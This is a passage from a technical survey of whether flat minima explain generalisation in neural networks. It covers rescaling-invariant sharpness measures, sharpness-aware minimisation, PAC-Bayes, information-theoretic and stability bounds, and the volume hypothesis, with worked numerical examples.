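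*Flat Minima* (1997), the longer paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, defines a flat minimum by the size of the connected region where the error stays nearly constant. This definition makes all minima equally flat. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip has an area of 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and the same area over every further factor of ten, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region also has infinite volume for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

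The objection refutes the claim that sharp minima always generalise badly, but it does not show that ordinary training ends at minima like (10, 0.1). Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, rescaled trained networks and continued training them. Their flatness soon returned to a typical value. Comparing the flatness of networks trained in the same way could therefore still be informative.

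Dinh and colleagues also argue more broadly that a suitable change of coordinates can make any given minimum flat or sharp while describing the same functions. Flatness is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates. The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates transforms the prior and the posterior together.

### Measures that allow for rescaling

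Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021. It lets each weight move in proportion to its size, so for small ρ the average rise in loss becomes (ρ²/2) Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ². At (10, 0.1), the sum is 0.01 × 100 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, the same as at (1, 1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

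Sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's output. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes a classifier with no training errors more confident, which lowers both its cross-entropy loss and its sharpness without changing any predicted label. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed removing this effect by dividing the class scores for each input by their standard deviation. They also derived a normalised sharpness measure from PAC-Bayes theory.

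A simpler fix multiplies each layer's Hessian eigenvalues by the squared length of that layer's weight vector. Zhang, Reid and colleagues point out that this corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not for rescaling single units within it. Relative flatness, proposed by Henning Petzka and colleagues, corrects for both by weighting the curvature between each pair of units in a layer by the inner product of their weight vectors. They reason that raising a weight by 10% has the same effect as raising its input by 10%, so a network that is robust to relative changes in a layer's weights is also robust to changes in the features that layer receives.

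Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a further symmetry. Their attention layers use the query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and compensating in the other leaves the output unchanged. This mixes weights together as well as rescaling them. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that these symmetries make half of the weights in a typical single-head attention layer redundant. Adaptive sharpness does not allow for this mixing, so they define geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measures the worst rise in loss along the shortest paths between such points. They have to approximate these paths in real transformers.

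*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures curvature relative to how fast the network's predictions change with its parameters. The Fisher information matrix G describes this rate and is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to a label. The paper's measure is the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. A change of coordinates that preserves the predictions transforms G and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

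However, the proof requires G to have an inverse, which rescaling symmetries rule out. For example, if the two-weight network predicts its label with Gaussian noise of variance 1, then G equals H, which has an eigenvalue of 0 and therefore no inverse. Even if G were invertible, the trace of G⁻¹H would be the number of weights whenever G and H were equal, so the measure can distinguish minima only because the two matrices differ in trained classifiers. Zhang, Yang and Tu explain that the matrices are equal when the predicted probabilities match those of the data, which no network with finite weights achieves exactly for fixed labels.

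The table applies these measures to the two-weight example, leaving out the factor ρ²/2.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | reordering of hidden units |
| Hessian trace weighted by squared layer norms | 2 | 2 | rescaling of whole layers |
| Relative flatness of one layer | 1 | 1 | rescaling of layers and single units |
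| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 | any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function |
| Geodesic sharpness | 2 | 2 | rescaling, and mixing within attention layers |
| Fisher sharpness | undefined | undefined | any smooth change of coordinates, if G has an inverse |

In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to it, so the invariance is only approximate. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised their Fisher-based measure from 388 to 71,656 and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. But the ordinary Hessian trace also rose, from 0.8 to 144. The Fisher-based measure stayed close to 500 times the trace, so it added almost no information in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, the highest of four learning rates gave the lowest sharpness and the worst accuracy (61%), which they attribute to unstable training.

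### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Researchers can also steer training towards flat minima and see whether test error falls. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to minimise the worst loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This requires two gradient calculations instead of one, so a step takes about twice as much computation as usual.

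SAM and its variants have improved test accuracy on many architectures and datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite evidence that it is particularly helpful for vision transformers (transformers that classify images), which otherwise converge to very sharp minima. This is stronger evidence that flatness helps than a correlation would be, because SAM changes the training objective directly. But SAM also changes the whole course of training, so flatness may not be the reason it works. Earlier work by Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it matters whether SAM computes the uphill step on a small subset of the examples, and the simple picture of a wide valley does not explain why. SAM also uses ordinary distance in weight space, so the quantity it minimises is not invariant to rescaling.

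### Within one training recipe and across recipes

Most studies of sharpness and test error train many networks and compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two. This is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper one has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of 1 means that the flatter network has the lower error in every pair.

The correlation between sharpness and test error depends heavily on which networks one compares. Suppose three networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. The correlation is 1 within each group but about −0.63 across all six networks.

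Andriushchenko and colleagues found this pattern in 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, data augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the class scores. In 200 vision transformers, adaptive sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error, even among networks that shared these settings. All these networks had at most 1% training error, so unfinished training does not explain the result.

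Higher learning rates did produce flatter networks. This may explain why many earlier studies found that flatness helps, since a higher learning rate also often improves generalisation in image networks trained from scratch. But when a pretrained network is adapted to a new task, a high rate can destroy useful features, and the flatter network can then do worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Positive results come mostly from small datasets. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the average rise in loss and validation loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no such correlation at larger scale. In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, the correlation was near zero or negative. In 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different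 random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test set of unusual sentences where the models' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that flatness correlated much more weakly with generalisation in networks trained with Adam or Entropy-SGD than in those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, even though Entropy-SGD was designed to find flat minima. They consider flatness an imperfect local measure of the total volume of weights that compute the same function. This volume predicted test error more reliably than flatness did.

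Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the weak results for transformers came from ignoring the symmetries of attention. They compared adaptive and geodesic sharpness with the generalisation gap in three sets of models. The table gives the Kendall correlations, using the better of two versions of geodesic sharpness.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.86 |
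| 72 CLIP vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| 35 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlations, but their sign differs between tasks. Among the ImageNet models, the sharper model had the smaller generalisation gap in about 85% of pairs, though a smaller gap need not mean a lower test error. Da Silva and colleagues cannot yet explain why the sign changes, and they acknowledge that this limits the measure's use as a predictor.

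Diagonal linear networks suggest one reason, which is that the appropriate sharpness measure depends on the data. These networks multiply each input by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are separate weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with a suitable scaling of the perturbations, the average adaptive sharpness at a minimum is Σ|βᵢ| and the worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average sharpness is lower for the first (1 against 2), but the worst-case sharpness is lower for the second (0.5 against 1). The average measure suits data in which only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits data in which many do. Even with the appropriate measure, the correlation with test loss in their experiments was only about 0.8.

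## Proofs linking flat minima to test error

Sharpness correlates with test error in some experiments but not in others, and a correlation would not show whether flatness itself helps. Two kinds of proof address that question more directly. PAC-Bayes proofs add noise to the trained weights and use the fact that this noise raises the training loss less at a flatter minimum. Stability proofs use the fact that gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle in a sharp minimum. Both need more than flatness to give a useful guarantee, and other proofs show that some very flat networks generalise badly.

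### Noise around the trained weights

Take a network with trained weights w and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Let the resulting distribution be the posterior Q in the PAC-Bayes theorem, and let the prior be a Gaussian of the same width around the initial weights w₀. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². If we split the training error of the noisy network into the error at w and the rise caused by the noise, the theorem becomes

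R(Q) ≤ R̂(w) + [ average of R̂(w + noise) − R̂(w) ] + √( (‖w − w₀‖²/2σ² + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The term in square brackets is the expected sharpness. The last term is close to ‖w − w₀‖/(2σ√n), because the logarithm is only about 9 for 50,000 examples.

Suppose the weights move a distance of 10 during training on 50,000 examples. If the minimum is flat enough to tolerate noise of 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats and the complexity term is about 0.22. If it tolerates only 0.05, the divergence is 20,000 nats and the term is about 0.45. Doubling the distance to 20 while keeping the noise at 0.1 also gives about 0.45. Flatness therefore determines the complexity term only together with a norm, here the distance from the initial weights.

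For small σ, the expected sharpness is about σ²/2 times the trace T of the Hessian. (The error count has no useful Hessian, so this applies to a smooth loss between 0 and 1.) Choosing σ to minimise the sum of the two terms gives roughly

1.5 × ( T‖w − w₀‖² / 4n )^(1/3)

With a distance of 10 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.26 for a trace of 10 and 0.55 for a trace of 100. Doubling the distance cancels the benefit of a trace four times smaller. Strictly, σ has to be chosen from a grid fixed in advance, which adds very little.

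The rescaling objection affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it holds. In the two-weight network that outputs w₁w₂x, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises both the trace and the squared distance from zero from 2 to about 100. The bound becomes about 14 times larger for the same function, so it is needlessly loose at the second point.

As with other PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee covers only the noisy network. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019), which introduced Tsuzuku's normalised sharpness, rearranges a PAC-Bayes bound to cover a single deterministic classifier. The difference in test error between the fixed network and its noisy copies does not undermine the guarantee if noise never lowers the test error. This is plausible near a good minimum but does not follow from the theorem.

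### Bounds with gradients in them

*A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima* (Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) measures flatness by the squared length of the loss gradient, averaged over the noisy weights. This average stays small around a flat minimum.

Their proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average squared loss. For each example, that splits into the variance of the loss under the noise and the square of its mean. The Poincaré inequality says that for Gaussian noise the variance is at most σ² times the average squared gradient length. For the other part, they assume a constant C such that the squared mean loss, averaged over examples, is at most C times the mean loss. (A loss that never exceeds C satisfies this automatically.) With the simplest choice of a free parameter, the result is

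R(Q) ≤ 2R̂(Q) + 2C(KL + ln(1/δ))/n + (σ²/C) × (average squared gradient length)

The KL term now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With C = 0.5 and 5,000 nats, it is 0.10 instead of 0.22. But the bound counts the training loss twice, and its gradient term is an average over new examples, so one cannot compute it from the training set. A further theorem uses training gradients instead, but requires the gradients to change smoothly and to satisfy an assumption like the one about C.

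Haddouche and colleagues do not evaluate the bound. They track test error and C, which fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 as small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used noise of σ = 0.0001. With a prior of the same width and 60,000 examples, the KL term alone would exceed 1 once the weights had moved about 0.04 from the centre of the prior. The experiments therefore support the assumption about C but do not show that the bound is informative.

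Flatness also controls the KL divergence for the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density at each w by exp(−γR̂(w)), so weights with a lower training loss gain probability. If the prior is a Gaussian of width s, Haddouche and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most γ²s²/2 times the average squared length of the training gradient. The distance from the initial weights no longer appears in the bound. However, γ has to be large for the posterior to fit the data well. With γ = 50,000 and s = 0.1, the average squared gradient length must be at most 0.0004 for the bound to be 5,000 nats or less. Haddouche and colleagues give no numbers for this bound either.

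Ahmed and colleagues tried to derive a PAC-Bayes bound from their Fisher-based (Riemannian) sharpness, which would make the guarantee independent of the choice of coordinates, but their proof has an error. When the posterior and prior have different widths, the KL divergence includes the term (d/2)(r − 1 − ln r), where d is the number of weights and r is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. They replace this term with dr/2, which is too small whenever r is below about 0.37. At r = 0.01, the correct value is 1.8 nats per weight, but they use 0.005. The final formula also has the sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what they describe. They do not evaluate the bound numerically.

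### Information about the training set

A related family of bounds uses the mutual information between the training set and the final weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information in nats and n is the number of training examples. With 5,000 nats and 50,000 examples, the bound is again 0.22. It limits the average gap over many training sets but gives no guarantee for a particular one.

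The final weights of stochastic gradient descent can contain unlimited information about the training data, so the proofs analyse a hypothetical training run with added noise. The noise reduces this information, but the bound must also account for how it changes the loss, especially in sharp directions. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one such bound from 2022 rose as the batch size fell, while the actual generalisation gap shrank.

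Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, prove a bound that is small if networks from repeated runs differ mainly in directions where the loss is flat. They let the imaginary change to the weights depend on everything in the run, including the training data and the final weights. The change can then cancel most of the differences between runs along flat directions, where it barely affects the loss.

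Unlike the previous two papers, this one evaluates its bound. The researchers trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at each setting and also tested fully connected networks on MNIST. The bound was only slightly above the measured gap between training and test cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10, and it changed in the same direction as the gap when they varied the batch size or learning rate.

However, the bound's tightness depends heavily on held-out data. The bound needs gradients of the test loss, which Peng and colleagues estimate on held-out images. In the experiments, the information-theoretic terms nearly vanish, and almost all of the bound is a penalty that depends on these test gradients. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound therefore can't certify a network using its training data alone, though it does give some insight into which kind of flatness matters.

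Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, analyse how much the predictions change when one noisy label is replaced, rather than adding noise. For regression with weight decay of strength λ, they bound the expected gap by a term of order √(d_eff/n), provided the average training loss stays bounded. The effective dimension d_eff is the trace of (H⁻¹G)², where H is the Hessian of the regularised loss, G is the average of ggᵀ, and g is now the gradient of the network's prediction.

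When the network is linear in its weights, a direction in which G has eigenvalue μ adds (μ/(μ + λ))² to d_eff. With λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.98 and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 adds almost nothing. Raising the first eigenvalue from 1 to 100 hardly changes d_eff, but would make that eigenvalue dominate the Hessian trace. d_eff therefore roughly counts the steep directions instead of adding up their steepness. Kharel and colleagues report that the bound agrees with observed gaps on synthetic and benchmark data. But the bound covers only new labels for the training inputs, and it requires a Hessian with no completely flat directions.

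Other bounds use the shape of the path that the weights follow during training. If covering the visited weights with balls of radius r takes about r^(−k) balls as r shrinks, the path has fractal dimension k, which can be far below the number of weights. Umut Şimşekli and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under assumptions about the training process, the largest gap between training and test error along the path is at most of order √(k/n), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. Later versions add a hard-to-compute term for how much the path depends on the data. A real run visits finitely many points, so its path has dimension zero. In 2024 Rayna Andreeva and colleagues therefore replaced the dimension with topological quantities such as the length of the shortest tree connecting the visited weights. The evidence that these measures track generalisation is mixed. Charlie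 Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that differences in training settings explain part of the correlation, and that fractal dimension does not predict the gap for networks trained from poor initial weights.

### Minima where gradient descent can settle

Suppose gradient descent with step size η is close to a minimum, and the loss has curvature λ in some direction. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The distance does not grow if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ ≤ 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but get closer to it, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so they move further away with every step.

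Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η. In practice, this eigenvalue often rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out what this implies for a network with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and a squared loss. Such a network computes a chain of straight segments. At every point where the loss is twice differentiable, it satisfies

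Σ g(x) × |change of slope at x| ≤ λmax/2 − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

The sum runs over the kinks between segments, L is half the mean squared training error, and all inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. At a minimum where gradient descent can settle, 1/η can replace λmax/2. The bound does not include the number of hidden units, so it limits how much a flat network of any width can bend.

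The weight g(x) depends on the training inputs and is largest near their middle, so flatness constrains the function well in the interior of the data but hardly at all near the edges. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g(x) is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With η = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the right-hand side is 10.5, so a single kink can change the slope by at most 75 at the centre and about 61,000 at x = 0.9.

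The inequality also implies that gradient descent with large steps cannot memorise noise. If n evenly spaced points have independent noise in their labels, a function that passes through all of them needs about n kinks. Since neighbouring points are about 2/n apart, each kink changes the slope by an amount proportional to n. The total bending, and with it the largest eigenvalue, therefore grows at least as fast as n². Gradient descent can settle on such a function only if its step size is at most of order 1/n².

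Qiao and colleagues turn limited bending into a guarantee by applying uniform convergence only to functions found at flat minima. In the interior of the data, a finite list of functions approximates all of these to within ε, and the logarithm of the list's length is of order ε^(−1/2). Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the list then show that the generalisation gap is at most of order ε + ε^(−1/4)n^(−1/2). Choosing ε to minimise this bound makes it of order n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms, so ten times as much data shrinks it by a factor of about 2.5.

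If the network also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared distance from the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5). No method can improve on this rate for functions with limited bending, and methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, including kernel regression, provably cannot match it. Larger steps force the network to learn smoother functions, but beyond some point these cannot bend enough to follow the true one. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a good fit, though it did in the paper's experiments.

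### More than one input

The one-dimensional result in favour of flat minima weakens quickly as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to inputs drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, this time including its edges. It proves that the gap of flat solutions is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)) and, in the worst case, at least of order n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks trained to have small weights, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

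The table converts these rates into the increase in data needed to halve each limit.

| Input dimension | Upper limit for flat solutions | Lower limit for flat solutions | Upper limit for low-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 4.2 million times | 45 times | 16 times |
| 20 | 4.4 trillion times | 1,450 times | 16 times |

The true worst case for flat solutions lies between the two limits. In eight or more dimensions, even the lower limit falls more slowly than the rate for low-norm solutions, so the disadvantage of flat solutions is not due to a loose proof.

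A ReLU unit that is active on only a few training examples adds little to the curvature, however large its weights are. In the bound for d dimensions, a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre of the ball is multiplied by a factor of about (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the edge, this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten. A high-dimensional ball also has exponentially many directions in which a plane can cut off a small cap containing few data points. A flat network can fit noise by assigning units with large weights to many of these caps, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering.

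They observed it in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue stayed near 2.2, as the theory predicts, and each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the label noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. In another experiment with five inputs, the flat networks' error fell only as about n^(−0.1), while the error with weight decay fell faster than n^(−0.5).

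These rates assume that inputs are spread evenly through a ball, which photographs are not. Flatness might give a stronger guarantee if real data occupy a much smaller set of directions, but Liang and colleagues leave other distributions and deeper networks to future work.

### Very flat networks that generalise badly

The stability results use a squared loss, whereas classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its multi-class version, the cross-entropy. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) proves that flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation under the logistic loss.

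For n evenly spaced inputs with any labels, even random ones, one can construct a network that gives each training example's assigned label a score of γ. When γ is large, the logistic loss is almost flat at these predictions, because its curvature with respect to the score is about e^(−γ). The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 1,000 examples and γ = 30, this expression is about 0.000003, and it approaches zero as γ grows.

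Here a network that has memorised noise becomes flat just by becoming confident, whereas Dinh and colleagues made good minima sharp by rescaling. Qiao and Wang do not claim that gradient descent ends up at these flat solutions that memorise noise. Their positive results again need something besides flatness. One limits the gap if the weights are bounded. Another gives nearly optimal rates between the leftmost and rightmost inputs where the network is unsure of the label, provided that its test loss is already fairly close to the best possible.

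Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the relationship between flatness and generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the data and the architecture. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest possible networks generalise badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well. This third case is the most damaging to the idea that low sharpness alone explains generalisation, because something else must explain why the algorithms find networks that generalise well.

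Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, present a theorem in the opposite direction. They assume Gaussian inputs and as many training examples as input coordinates. Each label is the sum of a few functions, each depending on a single direction of the input, plus a little noise. The network has one hidden layer with at least as many units as training examples, and its activation function is the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which keeps a small slope for negative inputs) or the square. The network must also be able to represent the true function closely.

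They measure sharpness by the Hessian trace and compare it with the smallest trace of any network that fits the training data exactly. Rescaling cannot take any network below this minimum. They prove that every interpolating network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has test loss that goes to zero as n grows. They also describe a class of bad ReLU networks, whose hidden units point away from the true directions and whose trace they put at no less than √n times the minimum.

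Vardhan and colleagues argue that the counterexample of Wen and colleagues does not apply because it requires every training input to be a corner of the inputs' convex hull, which they say is unlikely for Gaussian data. But d random points in d dimensions are always corners of their convex hull. A direct calculation also casts doubt on the theorem for plain ReLU units.

Since the d inputs are linearly independent, a network can have a separate hidden unit for each example, active only on that example. When the weights are rescaled to minimise the trace, the trace is the average of 2|yᵢ|‖xᵢ‖ over the training set, where ‖xᵢ‖ is about √d. If the true function is a single ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1, |yᵢ| averages 0.4, so this memorising network has a trace of about 0.8√d. A network with only the true unit has a trace of about √d.

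The memorising network is thus slightly flatter than the correct one. On a new input, about half of its units switch on at once, and its average prediction grows at least as fast as √d, while the true labels stay around 1. The theorem therefore seems to fail for ReLU units when there are only as many examples as input coordinates. With more than about 2d examples, units that respond to a single example usually do not exist, so the theorem might hold for a larger training set. The construction also does not work for leaky ReLU units, which respond to every input.

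## The volume of weights that fit the data

Flatness describes the loss around one trained network, but the weights that fit a training set are usually scattered throughout weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, most of these weights give networks that generalise well. Almost any method that fits the data would then find such a network, and gradient descent would need no special bias towards them. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed this explanation after training small networks without using gradients.

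Volume here means probability under a prior, usually the distribution from which training draws its initial weights.

### One basin and the total volume

A basin is a connected region of low loss around one trained network. The total volume of a function is the prior probability of all the weights that compute it, wherever they lie. Suppose function A has a single basin with prior probability 10^(−100), while function B has 10^20 separate basins, each with prior probability 10^(−110). Each of B's basins is far smaller than A's, but weights drawn from the prior are 10^10 times more likely to compute B than A.

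Basin volumes differ by enormous factors because weight space has so many dimensions. If one basin extends 1% further than another in each of a million directions, its volume is about 10^4,300 times larger. Such differences in volume could explain why ordinary training never produces networks like the one Huang and colleagues deliberately trained to fit its training images but fail on new ones.

Volume alone cannot determine how well a function generalises, because that depends on the true labels. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore treats the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, so if the true labelling is simple, a large share of the weights that fit the data should compute something close to it.

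### A guarantee for random search

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use this idea to prove a theorem about guess and check, a procedure that draws random weights from the prior until the network labels all n training examples correctly. Let p be the chance that a single draw gives a network that computes the true labelling function.

The chance that none of the first T draws computes the true function is (1 − p)^T, which is at most e^(−pT). A few times 1/p draws therefore almost certainly include it. Since the true function fits every training set, the search has stopped by then. The draws do not depend on the training data, so the first T networks form a finite class fixed in advance. The finite-class bound for models with zero training error applies, with ln T, or roughly ln(1/p), as the complexity. After adding up the chances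 of failure, Buzaglo and colleagues find that the test error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ( −ln p + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

The theorem requires p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5. Suppose p is 2^(−1000), ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. Then −ln p is about 693 and 3 ln(2/δ) is about 9, so about 14,000 examples are enough. The search might take up to about 2^1000 draws, which is too many to run, but the guarantee holds for any method that picks fitting weights with the same probabilities.

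The theorem also limits what share of the weights that fit the data generalise badly. With high probability, the share with a test error of ε or more is below 2 exp(−(εn + ln p)/6). In the example, this bound is about 0.00015 for 15,000 training examples and about 10^(−22) for 20,000.

A standard PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar result for the average error. The posterior is the prior restricted to weights that fit the data, and its KL divergence from the prior is at most −ln p, because weights that implement the true function always fit. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers almost every individual draw.

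### Unused neurons

A uniform prior over weights can make some functions much more likely than others. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END". If a program takes 20 bits including its "END", a random string of 1,000 bits starts with that program with probability 2^(−20), and the other 980 bits have no effect. A shorter program is therefore more likely than a longer one, even though all strings are equally likely.

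Unused neurons work like the ignored bits. Suppose a narrow network, the teacher, produces the true labels, and every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wider network of the same depth computes the same function if some of its neurons copy the teacher and the others do not affect them. In an ordinary network, every connection from an unused neuron to a used one must be zero. If each neuron also has its own scale factor, as with batch normalisation, setting its scale and bias to zero switches it off, and its other weights can take any value. For layers of width dₗ in the wide network and d*ₗ in the teacher, −ln p is at most

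ordinary network: ln Q × Σ d*ₗ(dₗ₋₁ + 1)

network with scale factors: ln Q × Σ (d*ₗd*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ)

The table shows this calculation for networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers, one output and 2-bit weights (Q = 4). Each hidden layer has 1,000 neurons in the wide network and 20 in the teacher.

| What the bound counts | Number of weights | Examples needed for 5% error (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of the wide ordinary network | 1,103,001 | 31 million |
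| Weights that must be right, ordinary network | 23,041 | 639,000 |
| Weights that must be right, with scale factors | 6,422 | 178,000 |
| Weights of the teacher, with scale factors | 2,502 | 69,000 |

With scale factors, the penalty for extra width grows only in proportion to the width, so p depends mainly on the smallest network that can produce the labels.

No one knows whether a small enough teacher exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for the bound to match networks' actual test errors on ImageNet. To match ResNet-18's error of about 30%, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's error of 25%, it could have only a twentieth as many channels as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 weights. They note that ordinary training might not find such a network even if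 it exists.

This is a strong assumption, because the ResNet-18 teacher would have to label every ImageNet image correctly with about 60 kilobytes of weights, when the full-sized network gets 30% wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for teachers that make mistakes, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They extend the theorem to two-layer networks with continuous weights, if the data lie some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For Gaussian data, this distance was so small that the bound was no better than the one for rounded weights.

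The bound is correctly higher for random labels. With two classes, random weights fit a typical random labelling of n examples with probability at most about 2^(−n), so the upper bound on the error is at least ln 2, or 69%, which is worse than the 50% error from guessing.

### Noisy labels

The theorem assumes that a fixed function produces all the labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) allows a fraction ε* of the labels to be flipped. It studies deep networks with binary weights and units that output only 0 or 1.

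A network that fits a training set with randomly flipped labels has to memorise which labels are wrong. This takes at least H bits per example, where H is the entropy of the flips (0.47 bits if 10% of labels are wrong). Harel and colleagues prove that about nH binary weights, close to the minimum possible, are enough to memorise the flips in n examples. They also show that, for large training sets, a typical network that fits the data has an error of at most about 1 − 2^(−H), which is 28% when 10% of labels are wrong.

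If the flips are independent of the inputs, the error on new examples is close to 2ε*(1 − ε*), or 18%, when measured against labels that are themselves 10% wrong. Measured against the true labels, the error is about 10%, roughly the same as the fraction of training labels that were wrong. Researchers call this tempered overfitting. Memorising the noise does lasting harm, unlike in benign overfitting in linear regression, but the predictions are still much better than guessing.

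### The marginal-likelihood bound

Nobody can calculate p for a real task, because the true function is unknown. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use P(S), the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set S. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. For a network drawn at random from those that fit, their theorem states that

−ln(1 − test error) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

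with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and 1 − γ over the draw. For 10,000 examples, δ = γ = 0.05 and P(S) = e^(−1000), the test error is below 9.7%. For random labels with P(S) = 2^(−10,000), the limit is 50%, the error rate of guessing. The formula never gives 100% or more, so for two classes the bound is informative only if it is below 50%.
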